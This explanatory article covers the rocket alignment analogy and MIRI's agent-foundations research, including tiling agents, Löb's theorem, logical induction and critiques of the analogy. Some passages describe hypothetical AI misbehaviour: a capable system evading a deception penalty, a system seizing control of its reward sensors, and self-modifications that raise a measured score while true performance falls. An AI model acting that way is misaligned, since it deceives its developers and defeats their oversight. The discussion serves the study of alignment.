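# The rocket alignment analogy in AI alignment research

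## What is the rocket alignment analogy, and where did it come from?

The rocket alignment analogy compares AI alignment, the present-day problem of getting an advanced AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, with an imaginary research problem. In the imaginary problem, people who have learned to fly, but have neither calculus nor a theory of how bodies move in space, want to land a rocket on the Moon. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used the analogy to explain why MIRI worked on abstract mathematics when everyone else in the field seemed to be building things. Soares published it as an essay at the end of 2015, and Yudkowsky as a fictional dialogue in 2018.

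### Alignment, MIRI and agent foundations

Pointing an AI system at a goal is a problem, though it may not look like one. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a very capable robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. The developer writes the job as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score: 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. As Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of a 2016 talk, that score leaves out everything else the developer cares about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also gives the robot no reason to stop. However full the cauldron looks, another bucket might very slightly raise the probability that it is full, so the robot keeps pouring.

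MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that published a review of MIRI in 2016, the institute spent several years mainly writing for the public and co-hosting a conference. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. It was a small organisation outside mainstream academia, with a budget of about $2 million a year at the time of the review.

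Its main research programme, agent foundations, was mathematical research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* places most of its open questions under "highly reliable agent designs", meaning designs that would keep pursuing a set of objectives even in situations the programmers never envisioned. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The topics included how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out, how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it acts on, and how a reasoner can justifiably trust its own reasoning. The papers contained proofs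 and toy models, and had nothing an engineer could install in a product.

People asked what this had to do with safe AI. MIRI's answer was that somebody has to be able to think clearly about the subject before anyone attempts a design. It later called the work of getting to that point "deconfusion". The rocket story is meant to make that answer vivid.

### From essay to dialogue

The story first appeared in print in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which Soares, then the institute's executive director, published on 31 December 2015. He thanks Yudkowsky for the idea. The essay began as an attempt to rewrite an early draft of Yudkowsky's dialogue as ordinary prose, so the dialogue is older than its publication date suggests.

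Soares asks readers to imagine that humans developed heavier-than-air flight before they had a firm grasp of calculus or celestial mechanics, the theory of how bodies move in space under gravity. He then compares the jobs in a Moon mission to work on AI. Engineers have to build a rocket that goes up without exploding, which corresponds to making AI systems more capable. Safety engineers have to provide strong materials, escape systems and life support. Their counterparts in AI make the insides of software easier for humans to inspect, or make sure that a system fails gracefully. Somebody also has to choose a landing site, which corresponds to deciding what a powerful AI system should be for. Soares expects moral philosophers and psychologists to do much of that work.

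The remaining job is to work out a path that ends at the chosen place. Soares calls this rocket alignment, and he puts MIRI's research there. A space programme could do all the other jobs well and still miss the Moon. Soares thinks the understanding of AI alignment is at the "what is calculus?" stage, and he admits that this stage is awkward. Someone who does not yet have the concept of gravitation cannot easily tell it apart from a dead end such as the aether, the substance physicists once thought filled space, even though in hindsight it is obvious that the first rocket theorists should study gravitation.

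Yudkowsky made similar points in 2016, briefly in a comment on the blog Slate Star Codex and at length in a talk at Stanford University on 5 May. The abstract of the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), shows how basic he considered the open questions. In it, he asks whether you could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to put one strawberry on a plate safely if you could specify exactly what it prefers.

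The talk also contains the idea of confusion that the dialogue depends on. Yudkowsky proposes testing for confusion by asking whether you could solve the problem with a computer that had unlimited speed and memory. His example is chess. In the nineteenth century Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, and that the mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, must therefore have a person inside. It did, but Poe's general argument was wrong. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power. This gave the field an understanding of what a solution would be. It then lacked only speed and better algorithms, though it took another 47 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion. Yudkowsky argues that most alignment problems are at the stage chess was at before Shannon, and that even with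 an unlimited computer he could not write the program for a friendly AI.

Near the end of the talk he also says that alignment is difficult in the way that rockets, space probes and cryptography are difficult. This comparison is about how hard the work is and how little room there is for error. Readers often confuse it with the rocket alignment analogy, which is about what kind of knowledge is missing.

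In October 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's dialogue under the title *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, with a note that it builds on the Stanford talk.

### Alfonso and Beth

The dialogue is set in a world that has airplanes, stratospheric weather balloons, telescopes, Google, North Korea and a mathematics of cannon fire going back to the sixteenth century, but no calculus or Newtonian physics. One of the two speakers assumes that the Sun circles the Earth. Yudkowsky never states this premise outright. He opens with a hint that science in this world took a very different course, and some early readers failed to work out the rest.

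Alfonso is a polite, sceptical outsider who has kept up with airplane design and has heard talk of "spaceplanes". Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She worries that if you point a rocket at the Moon and launch it, it will not end up there. She cannot tell Alfonso why, because her world, like ours shortly before Newton, has no orbital mechanics. She suspects that the right path is not straight, and that the rocket's nose may not have to point at the Moon at all.

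Alfonso misunderstands Beth's concern for most of the dialogue. He has read that malevolent spirits from the celestial realms might possess spaceplanes and turn them on their engineers, much as people in the real world read about machines becoming evil. Beth replies that her institute isn't concerned with spirits, although the newspapers are. Alfonso then asks whether she is afraid that ill-intentioned people will build spaceplanes. She says she isn't, at least for now, because it makes no difference whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches the rocket if none of them can aim it.

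Alfonso next guesses that the problem is wind. He knows that stabilising fins are important for safety, and he wonders why Beth's institute does not test fin designs with airplane engineers. Beth is glad that others do this work, but it is not the problem she is working on. When he asks whether she expects invisible barriers or fierce gales on the way to the Moon, she answers that the air up there is probably calmer, if anything. She does not want better maps of the lunar surface either, because there is little point in choosing a crater when nobody can hit the Moon.

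Beth's colleagues study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. They use cannonballs because the mathematics for them already exists. Alfonso concludes that they plan to shoot travellers into space from cannons, an idea that serious designers gave up long ago. Beth has written entire series of articles on why that would not work, and she repeatedly tells Alfonso that he is assuming too direct a connection between today's equations and future rockets.

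He also suspects her of wanting proofs for comfort. Beth denies that any theorem could guarantee where a real rocket will go. She says the work is meant to raise the odds of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

Alfonso suggests aiming at where the Moon is going to be, or adding steering fins, keeping the Moon in view and correcting the course along the way. Beth asks him to sketch the path that even a simplified version of his rocket would follow. He answers, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon", and won't be more specific, because real air is windy and real fuel runs out. The two never agree. Beth ends by explaining that an idea that merely feels as though it might work has about a 0% chance, while one that seems thoroughly solid might deserve 85% in good conditions.

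### The criticisms behind Alfonso's questions

Yudkowsky names no real critic. A draft of the dialogue existed before the end of 2015, so it cannot have begun as a reply to later criticism. Soares's essay also already has a rocket engineer who protests that rockets will not be fired out of cannons. Still, several of Alfonso's lines resemble what informed people were telling MIRI in 2016 and 2017.

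The best-documented case is the review by Open Philanthropy, which covered five recent papers or results that MIRI had put forward. Four technical advisers, all AI researchers, took part, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was then spreading quickly through the field. This is close to Alfonso's complaint about cannons, that Beth's institute has not kept up with how people now build aircraft. Yudkowsky has Alfonso use the phrase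 "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", modelled on "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the nickname for the older style of AI built from explicit logical rules.

Open Philanthropy also reported that it shared its advisers' intuition that safety research does best when closely tied to cutting-edge capabilities work. Alfonso suggests the same about fins and airplane engineers.

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead, "despite our strong reservations". MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date. A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded $3.75 million over three years, though it recalled that it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality hard to judge. Sceptics in 2017 also objected that they knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning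 had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system.

Alfonso is an easier opponent than these critics because he misunderstands what Beth is doing, whereas Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. One can accept every correction Beth makes and still doubt that MIRI's particular mathematics will be ready, or relevant, by the time powerful AI arrives. But Open Philanthropy admitted that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

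### Deconfusion

A month after the dialogue, Nate Soares used it in MIRI's November 2018 research update to explain what the institute was trying to achieve. He writes that solutions to MIRI's mathematical problems would clarify ideas such as "alignment" itself, so that future developers could understand the problem properly, but would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. He defines such "deconfusion" as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

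Soares uses infinity as an example. At ten, he could not think coherently about how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. Neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned better concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out. He gives a similar example from electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about it but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few lines of mathematics that others could use.

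Soares thinks that AI researchers are still at the stage of the notes, or earlier. He says that even he would have to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining "optimization" or "aiming". He suspects that some alignment difficulties begin only when a system reasons about the real world, whereas a program that plays Go considers only the board. But it is unclear what counts as reasoning about the real world, since ancient humans did it without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. Like Beth, Soares finds that he cannot name the problem precisely, so he sends the reader back to the rocket analogy.

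According to the update, MIRI's deconfusion research by 2018 included building software to test its intuitions, as well as mathematics. Soares concedes that outsiders must judge the results mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. This leaves readers who don't already share MIRI's sense of progress with little evidence to check it against.

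### The four claims

The analogy contains four claims, though neither Soares nor Yudkowsky sets it out as a numbered argument. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

(A) People can build powerful vehicles by trial and error without the theory they would need to aim them. Soares grants that designing a working rocket without calculus would be enormously difficult, but he can imagine a civilisation that reaches space after many years of expensive attempts and only then finds that it cannot steer to a particular place. In a note, he adds a variant in which permanent cloud hides everything except the Sun and Moon. People there might understand motion on the ground quite well and never suspect that the same laws hold in the sky. The AI counterpart is a developer who builds a very capable system by experiment, without understanding how to direct it.

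AI researchers do not yet have that theory, and they do not know, even in principle, how to direct a powerful system at a chosen goal. Soares sees a symptom of this in the best theories of rational agents, which assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, although no real machine does.

In the analogy, steering in flight does not replace the theory. Soares holds that pointing the rocket and launching it would fail even with pilots trusted to correct its course. Beth suspects that fins may stop working at great height, and that a pilot there could adjust a good course but not reverse a bad one. The corresponding claim about AI is that developers cannot count on noticing and fixing a misdirected system once it is powerful.

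(D) The way to find the theory is to study idealised problems, which leave out the complications of the real world. The cannonball problem therefore assumes a perfectly round Earth with no air. Beth is less sure of this claim than of the others. She tells Alfonso that solving the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental about celestial mechanics, but adds, "Or maybe not!"

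## What do the cannonball and the tiny vectors stand for in AI research?

Yudkowsky gave Beth's puzzles names that readers of MIRI's papers would recognise. Her "tiling positions" correspond to MIRI's work on tiling agents, and her "logical undiscreteness" problem corresponds to its work on logical uncertainty. The rocket problems are school physics that a reader can check with a calculator, while the AI problems take longer to explain and researchers have solved much less of them.

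| In the story | The question in physics | The counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing the rocket at the Moon | Where does a rocket go once gravity acts on it? | Giving a powerful system a goal and expecting it to do what its developers meant |
| The cannonball that circles the Earth | What speed keeps a body in orbit? | Tiling agents: when can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does? |
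| Adding up tiny vectors | How far does a body travel while its acceleration keeps changing? | Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner treat facts it has not had time to work out? |
| Hitting the Moon with no wind and unlimited fuel | Which path leads there at all? | Programming an unlimited computer to make as much diamond as possible |
| Choosing a crater | Where should the rocket land? | Target selection: what should a powerful AI system be for? |

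### Aiming at the Moon

The Moon circles the Earth in a little over 27 days, or about 13 degrees a day. A flight there takes about three days. If Alfonso points his spaceplane at the Moon and flies straight, the Moon will have moved about 40 degrees by the time he arrives, and he will miss it by about 260,000 km.

Alfonso's remedy is to aim at where the Moon is going to be, but this fails too. Beth doesn't explain why in the dialogue on MIRI's website, but the reason is that gravity changes both the rocket's speed and its direction.

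The figures here ignore air resistance and the Moon's gravity. A rocket that leaves the ground at 11.1 km/s takes more than three days to cover the 384,000 km to the Moon, because Earth's gravity slows it all the way. Alfonso would therefore have to aim more than 40 degrees ahead of the Moon. If the rocket kept its initial speed, the trip would take under ten hours and he would aim only about 5 degrees ahead. A rocket that starts 1% slower, at 11.0 km/s, stops about halfway and falls back.

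Gravity also pulls the rocket towards the centre of the Earth, which bends its path unless it is moving directly away from that centre. A rocket hardly ever moves that way, because the ground it launches from is turning with the Earth at up to 465 m/s. A rocket leaving from a low orbit sets off parallel to the ground, on roughly the opposite side of the Earth from where it will meet the Moon. It then follows a long curve, so Beth is right to suspect that its nose may not have to point at the Moon.

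Developers aim an AI system by giving it a goal, usually a score to maximise. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, describes a small case in which this went wrong. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, set out to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. The algorithm instead produced something nobody had thought to rule out, a makeshift radio that used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers.

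Yudkowsky doesn't say which AI proposal Alfonso's plan to aim ahead of the Moon stands for, but Soares and Fallenstein's agenda contains a plausible candidate. Developers who fear that a system will deceive them might penalize it for deception. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to fail with a very capable system, because if it still stood to gain from misleading people, it would find a way that the definition of deception didn't cover. They would rather find a design in which the system gains nothing from deception. Their argument is reasonable, but it gave them no way to calculate how badly the penalty would fail or at what level of capability. Beth's objection can be checked more exactly, because anyone who knows Newton's laws can calculate how far Alfonso will miss.

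### The cannonball and the tiling agents

A dropped ball falls 4.9 m in the first second, and so does a ball fired horizontally from a cannon, whatever its speed. Over flat ground, the fired ball would always land. But the Earth curves away beneath it, by about 8 cm over the first kilometre and by 4.9 m over 7.9 km. A ball that travels 7.9 km in its first second is therefore still at its original height above the ground. It is also still moving parallel to the ground at the same speed, so the next second goes like the first. With no air to slow it down, it keeps circling the Earth, once every 84 minutes.

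Beth calls this "tiling" because the ball keeps returning to the state it started in, like a repeating pattern on a tiled floor. The solution also explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, which she says nobody in her world can explain. The Earth is always falling towards the Sun, but it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing it.

MIRI wanted a similar kind of repetition in AI. Soares and Fallenstein thought that humans would probably reach superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that improved itself or designed its successors. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about those changes, and its goals would have to persist through each one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled the problem in 2013, with help from Paul Christiano and others at two MIRI workshops. According to the abstract in the announcement, *Tiling Agents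 for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, tiling agents are those "whose decision systems will approve the construction of highly similar agents", with similar goals.

An agent cannot approve a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. The agent therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor. The obvious one is that the successor reasons the way the agent does, and that the agent's reasoning is sound.

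To study this precisely, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used agents that act only on proofs. Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a fixed system of axioms and rules called T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
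2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The first line is easy to prove, because it describes how the successor works. The second line is the problem, because it requires T to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a system able to do ordinary arithmetic proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can already prove P. The agent can therefore establish the second line only for actions it can prove safe without the successor's help, so it again has to check every action in advance.

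The theorem is easier to understand when P is a false statement. Suppose T proves "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". T can also prove that 1 does not equal 2, so it can prove that T never proves 1 = 2. This amounts to a proof that T is free of contradictions. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A version of T that could prove that everything it proves is true would therefore contain a contradiction, and from a contradiction it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

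The agent could get around this by building a successor that uses weaker axioms, since a strong proof system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But that successor would have to weaken the axioms again for its own successor, and so on. The goals might survive, but each generation could prove less than the one before it, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. MIRI calls the whole difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

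Alfonso would surely object that no practical AI system waits for a proof before it acts. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the obstacle may look like a quirk of formal logic, but they reply that engineers who need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software, often use formal proofs. They add that many of the same obstacles had already turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

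### What became of tiling

Löb's theorem turned out to be useful for another problem, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues wrote programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Some of these programs reliably cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit them.

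*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for programs with limited resources. Its DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate even though each first needs a proof about the other. If a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, the copies will find it and cooperate, which makes its conclusion true. Löb's theorem covers statements of this kind. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, guarantees that the proof exists once the programs' search limit is high enough.

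Other researchers tried to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements that stay consistent. The result matters outside MIRI's circle because most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of the faulty logics. The replacements repair the theory but are still some way from a design.

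A third approach drops the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show that they would in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not want to modify that later self when given the chance.

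Many agents fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. But before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, since that is worth $45 on average. An agent that decides after seeing the coin therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. Demski and colleagues work with "updateless" agents, which have no such reason because they always do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

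The first theorem by Demski and colleagues covers an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. Such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself, provided that the world rewards agents only for what they do and not for how they think. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust. A harder theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately and does not know in advance what it will choose, but it needs much stronger assumptions. A modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before finding it. They present their results as sketches and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go before they can provide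 significant practical advice".

By 2026 the question had a practical side, because programs built on language models now propose changes to their own code and an automated check often decides whether to accept them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a check always reaches a verdict, it cannot both accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs well if the check rejects it and badly if the check accepts it. A check that requires a mathematical proof of improvement never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The caution that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built into their agents has this drawback.

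Moser and colleagues also found that the problem goes away if the check has a time limit and a fixed number of proposals to consider, because it can then try them all. But the guarantee covers only the score that the check can measure. In their example, a program starts out solving all of ten tasks, but too slowly to score on any of them. The check approves every update, each of which speeds up one task and ruins another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The theorems place no limit on a check that consults a human.

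The paper cites the research on tiling agents as related work, but its proofs rest on older results in computability theory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on tiling more directly. It accepts the Löbian obstacle as a reason why a self-improving system cannot fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. That is a sensible use of the result, but the paper does not explain how developers could establish this trust.

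### The tiny vectors and logical uncertainty

Alfonso finds the tiny vectors even sillier than the cannons. He can't imagine future spaceplane pilots looking out of the window and wishing they had smaller vectors to correct their course.

Suppose a rocket starts from rest and its acceleration after t seconds is 6t m/s². Someone without calculus could estimate how far it goes in two seconds by cutting the flight into short steps and treating the speed and acceleration as fixed at their starting values during each step. Two steps of one second each give 0 m, because the calculated speed is still zero when the second step begins. Four steps give 3 m, eight give 5.25 m, and 80 give 7.70 m. For n steps the answer is 8 × (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 2/n) metres. As n grows, both brackets approach 1, so the distance approaches 8 m. Calculus gives 8 m directly, since the speed after t seconds is 3t² and the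 distance is t³.

Beth's colleagues have noticed that such sums approach a fixed value as the steps get smaller, but they have no general theory of why this happens or what the value will be. They ran into this problem at several points in their work on trajectories and decided to study it separately.

In the essay that MIRI published in 2015, Soares connects the analogy to AI. He explains that people need calculus to talk about curved paths at all, not to help pilots add faster, in a world where the best tools are based on the assumption that rockets fly in straight lines. Assuming that an agent knows every logical consequence limits the theory of rational agents in the same way.

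Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a very complicated machine that sends a ball to one of the two exits. You might not know where the ball will come out because you don't know which machine is in the box. Probability theory handles that well. But you might also have the machine's full plans and still not know, because you haven't had time to trace the ball's path. Probability theory cannot represent this second kind of doubt, because it assigns probabilities to the different ways the world might be, and that exact machine sends the ball to the same exit in every possible world.

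By the laws of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true as a matter of logic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

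This matters for alignment because any real system reasons under such doubt almost all the time, including whenever it predicts what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do. Soares worries that researchers have only a theory of unlimited systems to use when they try to work out what a limited one will do. He does not expect a disaster in which an AI system mishandles a sum. In a note he adds that a theory of logical uncertainty, like calculus, might help people build more powerful systems as well as aim them.

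Earlier attempts to supply the theory had problems. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues described an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to logical statements, but Sawin and Demski proved that year that no computer could even approximate it.

Garrabrant and colleagues modeled the problem as an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs one at a time. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This rule applies only to traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time).

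Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A trader can get rich by repeatedly selling those shares at 50 cents and paying out on roughly one in ten, without proving anything about any particular digit. To prevent this, the reasoner has to settle on a price of about 10 cents, if there is no quick way to predict the digits.

The main result is that a computer program can produce a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, states that such a program exists whatever process supplies the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues then derived many good properties from the trading rule alone. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent in the limit, and they follow patterns in mathematics long before the proofs arrive. A logical inductor can also hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs,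 and trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without the paradoxes that arise for the proof-based agents.

Before this work, it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory answer. That makes it the strongest example of deconfusion in MIRI's programme, and similar to what Shannon did for chess. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program wastes computing power, has no way of selecting what to reason about, and has properties that hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

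Calculus is more useful than logical induction here because people can use it to work out how accurate their approximations are. The formula for the rocket's distance, for example, shows that the error after n steps is about 24/n metres, so getting within a centimetre takes about 2,400 steps. Logical induction describes what good reasoning eventually arrives at, which is little help to someone who has to act by a particular date.

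Demski and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build on it nine years later. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to at the beginning, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. At any given time, a logical inductor also has probabilities for only a limited number of statements, all far shorter than a full description of its own beliefs, so the agent cannot weigh up the situations it may later face. Demski and colleagues suggest several repairs, some based on unpublished work, and conjecture that these will lead to a better tiling theorem.

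### Diamonds and the unknown destination

Soares's division of the work into safety engineering, target selection and alignment theory is partly about who should do what, and it lets alignment theory take the destination as given. He would leave safety engineering to the people who build the systems, and he points out that aerospace companies do not keep committees of ethicists to supervise their engineers. He also mentions a fourth kind of work, strategy research, for countries that want to reach the Moon during a cold war without starting a nuclear war.

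A reader who reviewed the dialogue in 2020 thought this made the story too favorable to MIRI. Everyone knows where the Moon is, so if you know how to get a rocket into space and how things move there, you know nearly everything you need to land on it. With AI, nobody can say exactly what a good outcome would be. The reviewer suggested that a fairer story would have Beth trying to reach the Moon without knowing how things move in space, what else is up there, or exactly what the Moon is. The reviewer also pointed out that once rocket engineers have the theory, they know which quantities they can adjust, such as launch angle and speed. It is much less clear what a developer would adjust after learning how superintelligent agents make decisions.

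Soares had already given a partial answer to the first point. In the essay on MIRI's site, he proposes a benchmark that leaves out ethics. He asks whether you could program an incredibly powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a great deal of money to reliably do something simple, such as make as much diamond as possible. He uses diamond because chemistry defines it exactly. Soares thinks a solution would complete a large share of alignment research, because steering confidently in any chosen direction is harder than then hitting a particular spot. He calls the diamond problem MIRI's version of asking whether you could hit the Moon if fuel and wind were no concern.

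The benchmark does show that ethics is only part of the problem, because agreeing on what is good will not solve it if nobody can direct a system to make diamond. But the benchmark does not separate the target from the aiming as cleanly as Soares would like. In MIRI's own agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the developers define diamond in terms of atoms while the system's model of the world contains no atoms, only quantum physics or some large computation that nobody can read. Someone then has to find out which parts of that model correspond to diamond. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem and list it as open. If the developers instead reward the system for what its sensors report, it may take control of those sensors and make no diamond.

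Rocket engineers do not have this difficulty. They can pick out the Moon with a telescope, and the rocket does not need a concept of the Moon to land there. An AI system that pursues a goal needs some representation of the goal, and getting the right one into the system is part of aiming it. So a narrower version of the review's objection holds. Choosing a target may well be a separate job for philosophers, as Soares says, but alignment researchers still have to convey it to the machine.

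### Have the idealised problems paid off?

Claim D was that the way to find the missing theory is to study idealised problems. This works well and quickly with the cannonball. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the cannonball is. If you treat the Moon as another cannonball, moving at its known speed of about 1 km/s, it falls 1.4 mm towards the Earth in one second. The cannonball falls 4.9 m, which is 3,600 times as far. Since 3,600 is 60 squared, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Newton made essentially this comparison. The same law gives the launch speed of 11.1 km/s for a trip to the Moon, as well as the slowing and bending that ruin Alfonso's plan. A few lines of arithmetic about an imaginary ball on an airless planet therefore lead to a law that anyone can check by observing the sky.

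MIRI's problems have not led anywhere so directly. Logical induction solved a large part of its problem, but only for a reasoner with practically unlimited time. The tiling problem has solutions for agents that satisfy very demanding assumptions. No one has met the diamond benchmark, and Demski and colleagues describe even the theorem they hope to prove next as "still woefully unrealistic". The results are connected, since the new work on tiling starts from logical induction, but no measured fact about the world has confirmed them in the way the Moon's motion confirmed the theory of gravity.

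None of these papers reports that a developer used a result on tiling or logical uncertainty to direct a working AI system. Moser and colleagues come closest to practical advice, recommending time limits, a fixed number of proposals, occasional retesting with a larger budget and some human judgement from outside the loop. Most of that is already common practice, and they reached it without MIRI's theorems. MIRI later concluded that research like its work on tiling and logical uncertainty was going too slowly. That does not refute claim D, because Beth never promised that the cannonball would be the right problem, and a theory can take much longer than a decade to become useful. But so far, the support for the claim comes from the usefulness of idealised problems in physics.

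## Is the story an argument or only an illustration?

Unlike either speaker, readers of the dialogue know about gravitation and calculus, and know that space programmes used them to reach the Moon. They can tell that Beth's suspicions about curved paths and useless fins are correct and that Alfonso's ideas about the Sun are wrong, so they side with Beth before she has given them a reason to. Nothing in the story shows that AI researchers are in her position.

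This is a charge of question-begging, which means assuming the conclusion an argument is supposed to establish. Here, the conclusion is that AI research lacks a basic theory it will need.

### The complaint

A reader who reviewed the dialogue in 2020, and who was sceptical of MIRI's approach but a fan of the institute, thought the rocket framing had unintentionally "stacked the deck" in MIRI's favour. Beth keeps making scientific claims that happen to be true, which sceptics of MIRI would probably find smug. Alfonso also never makes what may be the sceptics' best objection, that people could launch some rockets and learn from what happens. Any reply to that objection would depend on how much damage a failed launch does, which the dialogue leaves out. The reviewer still thought the dialogue was pretty good, but it didn't change their opinion of MIRI.

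Another reader, who was still learning about MIRI's research when the dialogue came out, became less convinced that the research was valuable. This reader expected real AI researchers to be much more competent than the spaceplane engineers in the story, and didn't see why the analogy was strong evidence that MIRI was right. A third was irritated that Beth never explains the physics, and suspected that she was evasive because she had no real point to make. That reader had missed the premise that nobody in the story knows calculus, but was still dissatisfied after someone pointed it out.

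The complaint has force because the same kind of dialogue can be written about bicycles, with Beth in the wrong. In this version, Beth warns that nobody can explain why a moving bicycle stays upright, and that people shouldn't ride one until they can answer such a basic question. Alfonso says he will just get on and steer, and he is right. People have ridden two-wheelers since 1817, and engineers were still correcting the explanation in 2011, when J. D. G. Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle that balanced itself without either of the two effects usually credited with keeping bicycles up. Beth reasons in much the same way in both dialogues. We know when to believe her because we know about rockets and bicycles, but we don't have that kind of knowledge about advanced AI.

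### The defence

In the discussion after the dialogue, an engineer took the side of the spaceplane designers, "perhaps because it's what I know". He thought once spaceplanes were in orbit and visibly missing the Moon, some mathematicians could put together a rough model in time for the next launch.

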